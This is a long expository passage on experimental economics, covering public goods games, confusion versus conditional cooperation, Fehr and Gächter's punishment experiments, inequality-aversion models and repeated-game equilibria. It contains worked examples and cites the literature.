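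The 2013 experiment had 236 participants, according to Live Science. They put about as much into the box as into the pool in the ordinary game. In a third version, where players also saw what each groupmate earned, they gave less than in the ordinary game. If people give because they care about others, showing them how their giving helps should not make them give less.

Equal average contributions in the black box and the ordinary game do not prove that the contributions have the same cause, though. Players who know nothing about the box lack the reason to start at zero that the instructions of an ordinary game provide, and a middling amount is a natural first guess for them. The black box shows how completely uninformed people behave, but not how many players in an ordinary game are uninformed, so it cannot be used to calculate the percentage of contributions due to error.

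### How learning from payoffs lowers contributions

The black box does allow a clean look at payoff-based learning, in which players repeat what has paid them well and drop what has not. In *Learning in a Black Box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) found that players were more inclined to change their contribution after a fall in their earnings than after a rise. Players also tended to give still more if giving more had raised their earnings, and to give less if it had lowered them.

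The second regularity can be simplified into an update rule. Let gₜ be what a player gives in round t and s a fixed step. Then

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + s if the player's contribution and earnings last moved in the same direction, and gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − s if they moved in opposite directions.

Suppose a player has 20 tokens, an MPCR of 0.4 and a step of 2. The other three players contribute 30 tokens in total every round. The player contributes 10 tokens in round one and tries 12 in round two.

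| Round | Gives | Earns | What the player does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26.0 | Tries giving more |
| 2 | 12 | 24.8 | Gave more and earned less, so gives less |
| 3 | 10 | 26.0 | Gave less and earned more, so gives less |
| 4 | 8 | 27.2 | Gives less |
| 5 | 6 | 28.4 | Gives less |
| 6 | 4 | 29.6 | Gives less |
| 7 | 2 | 30.8 | Gives less |
| 8 | 0 | 32.0 | Stays at zero |

This player never reasons about the game or reacts to the others, whose behavior doesn't change. A conditional cooperator in the same position would keep giving about 10.

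Feedback is noisier in real groups, where the change in a player's earnings is −0.6 times the change in their own contribution plus 0.4 times the change in the others' total. If all four players happen to raise their contributions by 2 together, each earns 1.2 more and wrongly learns that contributing more raises earnings. The rule reliably lowers contributions only if the players' changes are mostly unrelated, so that such coincidences cancel out. People seem to cope with the noise, since Burton-Chellew and West saw them learn to give less even when their partners were computers choosing at random.

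Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several behavioural rules across games that gave players different amounts of information. A rule aimed at raising one's own income fitted individual behaviour best, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of giving were clearer. Nax and colleagues likewise found that contributions approached zero about as fast with full information as with none.

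Other experiments of this kind give learning a smaller role. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information players needed to understand the game and compared the results with an ordinary game. Learning while confused explained 41 percent of the change in contributions over time, which they regarded as a lower bound. Their later paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), concludes that simple learning cannot generate the patterns usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that confusion does not necessarily raise average contributions.

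The best test of the two mechanisms gives players information about their own payoffs, their groupmates' contributions, both or neither. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) did this with 616 participants. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what the others gave. Conditional cooperators could also have reacted to payoff information, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the group's total from their own payoff. A player who gives 10 in the example above and earns 26 can infer that the others gave 30. But that doesn't explain why contributions fell less among players who saw only what the others gave, which is the information conditional cooperators need to react.

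The evidence from 237 published games does not decisively separate learning from norm following. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports that Burton-Chellew and West found a faster decline in contributions where it was easier to learn that free riding pays. A lower MPCR makes this easier to learn because each token given costs the player more. But a norm follower would also react to the MPCR. Under the utility function that Fehr and Schurtenberger proposed, a player does best by falling short of the norm by (1 − a)/2γ, where a is the MPCR and γ measures how much falling short bothers the player. This shortfall is 0.3/γ at an MPCR of 0.4 and 0.1/γ at 0.8, so norm followers' contributions should also fall faster when the MPCR is lower.

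### Conditional cooperation with computers

Houser and Kurzban's result was still consistent with some people being conditional cooperators, since people contributed nearly twice as much when grouped with other people as with computers. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested for conditional cooperators using the strategy method, but with computers as groupmates, so nobody else benefited from a contribution. Players divided into the same types as they do with people. About half were conditional cooperators, a share that *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* calls remarkably similar to the usual one, and these players were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. All of them had answered control questions meant to ensure that they understood it.

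The same people then played with each other. ZME Science reported that each had to click on a statement confirming that they were now playing with real people. They still responded to their beliefs about their groupmates in the same way.

This result is the most damaging one for the norm enforcement account, because a rising contribution schedule was its main evidence that people want to match others. If half of all players also match computers, the schedule alone cannot show what they want.

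### The reply: better training and borrowed norms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that the earlier players had not received enough instruction. In their two experiments, participants answered ten control questions with feedback and could not continue until their answers were correct. After this training, participants' types did differ significantly depending on whether they played with computers or humans, and they gave significantly more to humans. In a new test of whether they knew which choice would earn them the most, 2.5 percent of participants failed in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second.

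Two published letters disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment had still failed the question used in 2016, which asked whether the contribution that maximizes a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. The new question instead stated that the others had given 30 and asked how much to give to maximize one's own benefit. It would miss a selfish player who correctly answered zero but mistakenly believed that, in the actual game, giving more would make the others give more in the same round.

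Measured confusion depends heavily on how the question is worded. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40 percent failed a question similar to the new one, although they too had passed a quiz. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but people who misunderstand a game often don't know it. The 74 percent, by contrast, may be too high. The 2016 question is abstract, and some people may have answered yes because their earnings depend on what the others do, even if their best choice does not.

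In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the training made the difference. They also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers, which looks like confusion. Wang and colleagues held to their position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*.

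Wang and colleagues had already proposed another explanation, that social norms may be the main motive for contributing to computers. People live in groups that expect them to match others, and they may apply the habit to anything that looks like a group. Houser and Kurzban had raised a related possibility, that players wanted to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, who knew which of them had computer partners. They added that players might contribute out of kindness to the experimenter, since contributions save the research budget money.

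Behaviour in simpler games makes this plausible. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give the other, who has no say, so there is little to misunderstand. People still give something to partners they believe are machines, though less than they give to humans.

However, the idea fits badly with Bicchieri's definition of a norm. On her definition, people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to, but a computer has no opinion about what anyone ought to do. The habit would have to work without the beliefs that are supposed to sustain it. The idea also makes the norm enforcement account harder to refute, because giving to people and giving to computers would both count in its favour.

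One result points towards confusion instead. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment by Ferraro and Vossler in which players gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations rather than investments. If players were giving out of a habit of generosity, the word "donation" should have prompted them to give at least as much. The word "investment" may have led some players to expect a profit. Andreoni told players in his instructions that good investment decisions could earn them a considerable amount of money, and Houser and Kurzban followed those instructions closely.

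In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), 236 participants played in groups of four that included one bot, which the experimenters labelled either human or AI. Cooperation depended on the group's behaviour but not on the label. This suggests that people keep to their usual norms when a machine joins them. But the other members were still people who gained from every contribution, so the result is weak evidence about groups of one person and three computers.

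### Why subtraction can mislead

Subtracting what people contribute when playing with computers from what they contribute when playing with people measures social motives only if confusion is equally common in both games and nobody has a social motive for giving to a computer. Either condition may fail. The method underestimates confusion if the computer game is easier to understand, and overestimates it if people give to computers out of habit or concern for appearances.

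A deeper difficulty is that one person can have two sufficient reasons for the same choice. A player might wrongly think that matching the others' contributions pays best, and also want to match other people out of fairness. This player gives 10 tokens to a group of computers that average 10, and 10 to a group of people who do the same. Subtracting the first contribution from the second gives zero, so this method would attribute the player's whole contribution to error. But if the player understood the payoffs, they would stop giving to the computers and still give 10 to the people.

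Researchers can address this by correcting the mistake and testing whether participants still contribute when they play with other people. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants explicitly which strategies maximize individual and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on their contribution schedules, their beliefs or what they gave in a repeated game. The evidence would be stronger with proof that the information improved understanding. Some participants may not have absorbed it, as suggested by the 74 percent who failed the 2016 question after training.

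Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, varied the financial incentives to see whether participants' choices reflected an understanding of the game. They classed 38.8 percent of participants as strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others' contributions only when doing so made the group as a whole better off. These participants could hardly have made that distinction without some understanding of how the payoffs worked.

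The rank-pay and computer designs give fairly similar estimates of how much error alone could lead people to give. In the first round, Andreoni's rank-paid players gave 58 percent as many tokens as his ordinary players, and Houser and Kurzban's players gave 74 percent as much to computers as to people. By round ten the figures were 20 and 27 percent. Confusion is therefore a serious rival explanation for what inexperienced players do, including the schedules they fill in before any feedback, but a much poorer one for the contributions that remain after ten rounds.

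## The Fehr–Gächter experiments: paying to punish free riders

Misunderstanding the payoffs could lead a player to give tokens away, but it less obviously explains why a player would spend tokens to reduce someone else's earnings. Supporters of the norm enforcement account therefore rely heavily on two experiments that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000 and 2002. Both use the game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4.

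### Ten rounds with punishment and ten without

In the first experiment, 112 Zurich students from fields other than economics played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Forty of them played as Partners, in fixed groups, and the other 72 as Strangers. Some sessions started with the punishment rounds and others with the rounds without punishment. The students learned of the second set of rounds only after finishing the first. The instructions described punishment only as assigning points, without using the word "punishment".

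Fehr and Gächter also made it hard for Partners to build reputations. Each round, the screen listed the other three contributions in a new random order, so players couldn't tell whether the person who gave nothing in round three had also given nothing in round two. They saw how many punishment points they had received in total, but not who had assigned them or how much the others had punished each other. A Partner could still profit from punishing if it made the target give more in later rounds.

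| | Strangers without punishment | Strangers with punishment | Partners without punishment | Partners with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Tokens given, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Players giving nothing, last round | 75% | 8% | 53% | 0% |

All ten groups of Partners gave more when they could punish, and in the last round with punishment 82.5 percent of Partners gave everything they had. The Strangers' results come from only three sessions, and participants were repeatedly regrouped within each session, so the very small p-value that Fehr and Gächter report overstates the evidence. But in all three sessions, Strangers contributed more than twice as much with punishment as without it.

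A restart could account for some of this, since Andreoni's Partners also began giving again when he announced extra rounds, but they returned only to about their starting level. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, all six groups of Partners who gained the chance to punish in round eleven gave more in that round than in round one. When players instead lost that chance in round eleven, contributions fell immediately, despite the restart.

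In the last round with punishment, Partners and Strangers faced the same incentives because no future rounds remained, but Partners gave an average of 18.2 tokens and Strangers 12.3. Fehr and Gächter attribute the difference to experience, since a fixed group can settle on a common standard. Among Partners, 57 percent of contributions were within two tokens of their groupmates' average, compared with 26 percent among Strangers. Strangers' contributions in the last round ranged from nothing to everything, and only 14 percent chose the most common amount, 15 tokens.

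Cooperation was expensive to establish because punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target. In round one, groups with punishment earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without it. From round four on, Partners earned more with punishment than without it, but Strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In round ten, the gain was about 20 percent for Partners and 10 percent for Strangers.

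### Who punished whom

In 60 to 70 percent of punishments, someone who had given more punished someone who had given less. Larger shortfalls drew heavier punishment. Fehr and Gächter estimated that each token below the average of the other three brought a Partner an extra 0.42 punishment points and a Stranger an extra 0.24. For players above the average, how far above they were had no significant effect on their punishment.

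Punishment on this scale makes free riding unprofitable. A Partner whose groupmates give 17 tokens each earns 30.2 by matching them. Giving ten tokens less earns 36.2 before punishment, but about 4.2 extra punishment points cut that by 42 percent, to 21.1. A player who cares only about money and expects this treatment should therefore contribute, so high contributions under the threat of punishment are weak evidence about why people contribute. Self-interest does have trouble explaining why people carried out the threat.

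Punished players tended to give more afterwards. Partners who were punished after giving less than 20 tokens raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. The figures for Strangers were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens. Some of these increases might have happened anyway, because people who have just made an unusually low contribution often give more the next time. The immediate changes in round eleven are better evidence that the threat of punishment itself matters.

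### Nobody meets the same person twice

Participants in the Stranger treatment occasionally met again by chance. Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which this could not happen. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the Stranger treatment, punishment was about as heavy, and people still punished in the last round.

They used this kind of matching throughout the larger experiment in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). About 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, in varying order. The punishment rule was also simpler. In the first experiment, each punishment point took 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44, but only 2.4 from a contributor who had earned 24. In the second, each token spent on punishment always took three from the target.

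Players punished each other 1,270 times. 84.3 percent of players punished at least once, and 34.3 percent did so more than five times in six rounds. In 74.2 percent of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, about 39 percent of players gave everything and about 78 percent gave at least 15 tokens. In the last round without it, about 59 percent gave nothing. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a review of 83 experiments, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) put the effect of punishment on contributions in the 2002 study at 1.35 standard deviations, which is very large.

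The matching rules out the most obvious selfish reason for punishing, which is to make the target give more the next time the two players meet. It also rules out reputation as a motive. Later groupmates know nothing about a player's past, so nobody can become known as a tough punisher whom it is unwise to cheat, or as a generous person who deserves help in return.

Punishing in any round before the last could still benefit the punisher indirectly. The punished player might give more to a third person, who then becomes more generous and later meets the punisher. But the punisher would have to pay now for a small and very uncertain gain, and in the last round there is nothing to gain.

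Under this matching, punishment can still benefit other players. As the social theorist Jon Elster (2005) notes, if A punishes B and B then cooperates more, B's next partners benefit. A might punish for their sake, which would be altruism rather than self-interest but need not involve any norm or any anger at B. This motive can't explain punishment in the last round, when B has no future partners.

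The matching does not rule out the possibility that selfish subjects punish by mistake. Random mistakes would not be concentrated on low contributors, though. A better version of the argument is that even when people know they won't meet again, they act in the laboratory out of habits from everyday life, where they usually do.

Fehr and Gächter separate the immediate cause of punishment from the evolutionary reason why some people are inclined to punish, and leave the evolutionary question open. A person who gets angry at a stranger and pays to hurt them has a motive other than money, even if anger originally developed because it was advantageous. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, call the general pattern strong reciprocity, a tendency to cooperate if treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate.

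### Anger at free riders

To test whether anger is the immediate cause of punishment, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not taken part in the first experiment to imagine meeting a groupmate who had given 2 francs. In one version, the respondent had given 16 francs and the other two members 14 and 18; in another, the respondent had given 5 and the others 3 and 7. Respondents rated their anger and annoyance from 1 to 7.

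| | Others gave 14 to 18 | Others gave 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's anger at the free rider, average | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Anger expected from others if the respondent is the free rider, average | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The free rider gives 2 francs in both versions, so the difference in anger must come from what everyone else gave. This matches how players punished, and fits a norm that requires people to give about as much as their groupmates. In the 2002 study, which used the same kind of question, 47 percent of respondents rated their anger at 6 or 7 when the others had given a lot, and another 37 percent rated it at 5.

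People also expected others to be angry with them, which would help explain why contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished. But the first study asked about imaginary situations and did not measure anger in the people who punished. Its results make anger a plausible cause of punishment, but they don't show that the angriest players were the ones who paid to punish.

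### Disliking unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model that predicts punishment without mentioning anger or norms. People in the model care about their own payoff but dislike earning less than others, and to some extent dislike earning more. If player i earns xᵢ and there are n players, then player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

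The first sum adds up how far player i is behind each of the others, and α measures how much that hurts. The second adds up how far player i is ahead, and β measures how much that hurts. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

Suppose three players give all 20 tokens and one gives nothing. The contributors earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. If players can't punish, a contributor who holds back one token earns 0.6 more, narrows the gap with the free rider by one token and moves one token ahead of each of the other two contributors. The contributor's utility changes by 0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3, which is always positive because β is at most α and less than 1. One known free rider is therefore enough to make even strongly inequality-averse players cut back.

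Now let them punish at the 2002 price. A contributor who spends s tokens alone ends up with 24 − s, and the free rider with 44 − 3s. The gap between them shrinks by 2s, but the punisher falls s tokens behind each of the other two contributors, so the total amount by which the punisher is behind stays at 20. Utility is

24 − s − 20α/3

which falls by one for each token spent, however large α is. Spending more than ten tokens is worse still, because the punisher then also moves ahead of the free rider. A lone punisher never gains.

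If all three contributors spend 2.5 tokens each, they end up with 21.5, and the free rider, who loses 22.5, ends up with 21.5 too. Suppose one of them spends slightly less, by an amount d. That player earns d more, falls 2d behind the free rider, who now keeps 3d more, and moves d ahead of each of the other two. Utility changes by

d × [1 − 2(α + β)/3]

which is zero or negative if α + β is at least 1.5. Three people with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would therefore all be willing to pay their share. Nobody would want to spend more than 2.5 tokens either, since that costs money and makes the payoffs unequal again.

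A selfish player who expects this punishment should not free ride, because giving 20 tokens earns 32 and giving nothing earns 21.5. If three inequality-averse contributors always equalise payoffs, even partial free riding is unprofitable, since each token held back reduces the free rider's earnings after punishment by 0.525 tokens. Unlike selfish players' threats, this threat is credible, because these punishers prefer to carry it out.

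### Leaving the punishment to others

The example also shows why punishment is itself a public good. All contributors gain if free riders expect punishment, but each would rather someone else paid for it. Contributing to the pool while letting others pay for punishment is called second-order free riding.

If only two of the three contributors punish, each must spend four tokens to bring the free rider down to their own level. The punishers and the free rider end up with 20 each, and the contributor who spent nothing keeps 24. Each punisher now needs α + β of at least 3, twice as much as before. The third contributor doesn't want to join in, even if they dislike inequality just as much as the other two, because punishing would cost them money without reducing the total amount by which they are ahead of the others.

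In the model, the three contributors may also not punish at all. Since a lone punisher never gains, each will keep their tokens if they expect the others to do so. If α + β is at least 1.5 for everyone, any equal amount from zero to 2.5 tokens each is stable, because no contributor wants to spend more or less than the other two. Preferences alone therefore do not determine how much they punish. The players also need a shared expectation about the amount. A norm could provide one, but Fehr and Schurtenberger found little evidence of a norm that people ought to punish free riders.

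### How good is the evidence for the model?

A model with two free parameters per person can fit many results, so it matters how its users choose them. Fehr and Schmidt based their parameter values on behaviour in the ultimatum game and applied them to other games. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, objected that the ultimatum data do not determine those values and that the model's success in other games depended on convenient choices and selective use of evidence.

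A proposer who splits the money evenly in the ultimatum game may simply fear rejection. Otherwise, the even split implies only that β, the proposer's dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.5. In a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4, a player who holds back a token when everybody else gives everything gains 0.6 but feels discomfort worth β. The player therefore needs a β of at least 0.6 to keep giving for this reason alone. Fehr and Schmidt assigned exactly 0.6 to the 40 percent of people with the strongest dislike of being ahead. If they had assigned 0.55, which fits the even splits equally well, none of these people would be expected to voluntarily give everything.

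Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge of selective evidence in their reply of the same year, *On Inequity Aversion*. They said they had meant to show that one plausible distribution of preferences could account for behaviour in several quite different games, not to estimate that distribution precisely. Other researchers had since tested the model in many experiments.

This is a reasonable defence of the model as a demonstration that fairness and selfishness can coexist in one population, but a weaker one of the model as an explanation of punishment. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40 percent of people have α + β of at least 1.5, so three people chosen at random would all meet that threshold about 6 percent of the time. The odds are better for three contributors than for a random group, but 84 percent of the players in the 2002 experiment punished somebody.

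People also spent a little more on punishment than a dislike of inequality alone would explain. To equalise payoffs with somebody who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than they did, three contributors would have to spend between 5.25 and 7.5 tokens in total. In the last two rounds of the 2002 experiment, groups spent almost ten tokens on punishing people who fell that far below the average. Spending that much could leave the free rider poorer than the punishers.

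### Punishing intentions

People may instead punish because they think somebody has treated them unkindly. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, formalised this idea for two players. In his model, whether an act is kind depends on what the other person could have done instead and on what they believed would happen, and people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. They might therefore want to punish someone who kept 20 tokens but not someone who had none to give, even if the payoffs were the same.

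Inequality aversion and retaliation predict different behavior when punishment costs the punisher as much as the target. Spending five tokens to remove five leaves the gap between the two players unchanged and puts the punisher further behind the rest of the group. A person who dislikes inequality should never do this, but a person who wants to retaliate might.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) ran this test in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*. Cooperators still punished defectors at the one-for-one price, where punishment could not narrow the gap, and they spent more on it than when it could. Some defectors had also been punishing cooperators, but they stopped once doing so could no longer improve their relative position. Falk and his colleagues concluded that the desire to harm people who had acted unfairly was the most important motive. This conclusion counts against the inequality-aversion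 model, which Fehr co-invented.

Retaliation fits the norm enforcement account better than a dislike of inequality does, because judging an act unfair requires a standard of fair behaviour. But that standard could be private. The experiment shows what punishers want to do to free riders, but not whether they believe the group shares their view.

### What a token of punishment buys

In the 2002 experiment, each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied the number removed from one to four and compared these groups with others that could not punish. Contributions rose with each increase in effectiveness. When punishment was most effective, members contributed nearly all their tokens, and groups earned more than those without punishment. When punishment was weak,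 contributions still declined over time, and groups earned less than those without it.

Inequality aversion predicts this general direction. The table uses the earlier example of three contributors and one free rider, with a β of 0.6 for each contributor. It shows how much each contributor must spend to equalise all four payoffs, and how large α must be for none of them to want to spend less.

| Tokens removed per token spent | Each contributor spends | Everyone ends up with | α needed |
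|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | No value is enough |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 22.2 | 0.6 |

More people meet the condition as punishment becomes more effective. But a simple wish to retaliate would produce a similar pattern, because people usually buy more of something when it is cheaper.

Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, varied the punisher's cost as well as the target's loss. Their Dutch participants played six rounds over the internet in groups of three, with new groupmates each round. The four treatments covered every combination of a punishment point costing the punisher one or three tokens and the target one or three. People punished less when punishing cost them more or took less from the target. Cooperation held up only when a point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

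Balliet and Van Lange list four effects on contributions from this experiment (0.50, 0.21, 0.08 and −0.09 standard deviations) but don't say which price each belongs to. Only the effect of 0.50 is clearly different from zero, and it is much smaller than the 1.35 from the 2002 study, so the favourable price doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Egas and Riedl also found that participants earned least in the condition where punishment kept cooperation going. Six rounds with changing groups were too few for the extra contributions to make up for the money lost to punishment. People can thus be willing to punish at a loss and still consider carefully how large the loss is, and their willingness does not necessarily benefit the group.

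### Ten rounds or fifty

Among Fehr and Gächter's Partners, punishment cost the most at the beginning. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested whether the benefits would outweigh these costs in a longer game. Fixed groups of three played either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment, and knew the number of rounds in advance.

According to Balliet and Van Lange, punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations over 10 rounds and by 1.95 over 50. In the 10-round game, groups earned less with punishment than without it. In the 50-round game they earned more with it, because after the early rounds the threat was usually enough and players rarely had to pay to punish anyone. This also reduces the cost that second-order free riders leave to others.

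The experiment shows that punishment can benefit a group, but it is poor evidence about why individuals punish. A player with 49 rounds left with the same two people has a selfish reason to punish early if they might respond by contributing more. The matching used in the 2002 experiment removes that reason, but its groups break up before they can benefit from the punishment.

### When the target can hit back

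In both Fehr and Gächter experiments, players did not know who had punished them and could not respond within the round. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, added a third stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to reduce the punisher's earnings.

When players could punish their punishers, they retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Nikiforakis attributed the retaliation partly to a desire to get even and partly to strategy, since retaliating may discourage further punishment.

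The risk of retaliation raises the expected cost of punishing, so the fall in punishment is consistent with the finding that people punish less when it costs more. It also makes second-order free riding more attractive, because contributors who leave the punishing to others avoid both the cost and the retaliation. Fehr and Gächter found that people punish even when they cannot benefit from it later, but in Nikiforakis's groups this willingness was too weak to sustain cooperation once free riders could retaliate.

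## Games with no known last round: cooperation that self-interest can sustain

Players who expect to meet again can discipline a free rider without paying for punishment, because they can stop contributing. A self-interested player would carry out this threat, unlike a threat to spend tokens on punishment. The strongest self-interested explanation of cooperation is based on this threat. It requires a game without a known last round, and most workplaces and neighbourhoods are closer to that than to a ten-round experiment.

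### When the threat to stop is enough

Suppose that after each round the group plays another with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that all four players follow a strategy called grim trigger. Each player gives all 20 tokens as long as everyone has always done so, but once anyone gives less, they all give nothing for the rest of the game.

With an MPCR of 0.4, a player who cheats by giving nothing earns 44 tokens in that round instead of 32, a gain of 12. From then on everyone earns 20 a round instead of 32, so the cheater loses 12 each time. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ is 0.5. Cheating therefore brings no expected gain if δ is at least 0.5.

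For the general case, write m for the MPCR, n for the number of players and y for the endowment. Cheating gains (1 − m)y once and costs (nm − 1)y in every later round, so players keep contributing if

(1 − m)y ≤ (nm − 1)y × δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

Holding back only a few tokens is no better, since it also ends cooperation but gains less. Once somebody has cheated, giving can't restore cooperation, so everyone does best by giving nothing from then on. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

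| Players | MPCR | Value of one token to the whole group | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.62 |

In the last two rows, the group's return stays at 1.6 while the group grows, and the threshold hardly changes. Cooperation is still harder to sustain in large groups because a mistake is more likely, and one mistake ends cooperation for everybody. If each player has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake in any round, the chance that cooperation ends in that round is 8 percent in a group of four and 87 percent in a group of 100.

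Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, lists three conditions for this kind of cooperation: players must not discount the future too heavily, the group must be small, and information must circulate freely and without error. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) made the last condition more exact for large groups by proving that cooperation is impossible when monitoring yields too little information per member relative to how much players discount the future. Schemes that punish or reward the group as a whole, such as grim trigger, need much better conditions still.

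Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation even if they are anonymous, are randomly rematched each round and keep no records. So self-interest could in principle support cooperation among Strangers too, if nobody knew when the game would end. Fehr and Gächter's punishers knew which round was last, so the result doesn't apply to their punishment in that round.

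### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem generalises the grim trigger argument. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any average payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the public goods game without punishment, that minimum is 20 tokens a round, because anyone can keep their endowment.

Many outcomes can be equilibria within those limits. Giving nothing forever is still one, and so is giving 10 tokens each, backed by the same threat. A player who cheats gains 6 tokens once and loses 6 in every later round, so the threshold is again 0.5. The same threat can sustain any common contribution from 1 to 20 tokens, with the same threshold.

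Unfair arrangements can also be stable. Suppose three players always give 20 and the fourth never gives anything, and the three all stop contributing if one of them gives less. Each contributor earns 24 a round. A contributor who gave nothing would earn 36 in that round and 20 in each later round, gaining 12 once and then losing 4 a round. The three will therefore keep contributing, despite the permanent free rider, if the continuation probability is at least 0.75.

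The theory thus permits full cooperation without predicting it. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) describes two common complaints about repeated games with discounting: typically no combination of actions can be ruled out, and the predictions depend on all players knowing exactly how much the others discount the future. Because of the first problem, advocates of the self-interest account who explain an observed contribution by repetition show only that selfish players could have behaved that way.

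### Reputation when the last round is known

Most public goods experiments announce the number of rounds, which rules out the grim trigger equilibrium. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about the other player can restore cooperation.

The model has two players, Row and Column. Column believes there is a small probability p that Row can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Otherwise, Row is selfish and rational. If Row defects in the round after Column cooperates, Column knows that Row is selfish, and by backward induction both defect from then on.

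A selfish Row therefore has something to protect. With many rounds left, Column gains by cooperating in case Row really does play tit-for-tat, and Row shares in those gains by imitating such a player. Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0, and call the lone defector's payoff a and the lone cooperator's payoff b. Kreps and colleagues proved that Row certainly imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than

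(2a − 4b + 2p)/p

rounds remain. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a is 1.5 and b is −0.5. If p is 0.1, a selfish Row keeps up the imitation until 52 rounds are left, whether the whole game lasts a hundred rounds or a thousand. Applied to a ten-round game, the formula guarantees imitation at the start only if p is above 0.625. Kreps and colleagues note, however, that their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may go on much longer than the formula implies.

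The doubt can be very remote. Column may even know that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps up the pretence and Column pretends to believe it, because both profit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly concludes that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

The result depends on what kind of unselfish player people think they might face. Tit-for-tat is a rule for the whole game, but the conditional cooperators that Fischbacher and Gächter measured are closer to another type in the 1982 paper, a player who enjoys cooperating in any round in which the partner also cooperates. If only one player might be of that type and everybody knows that the other is selfish, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If both might be of that type, they can cooperate until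 near the end, but only if both expect this, so the problem of multiple equilibria returns.

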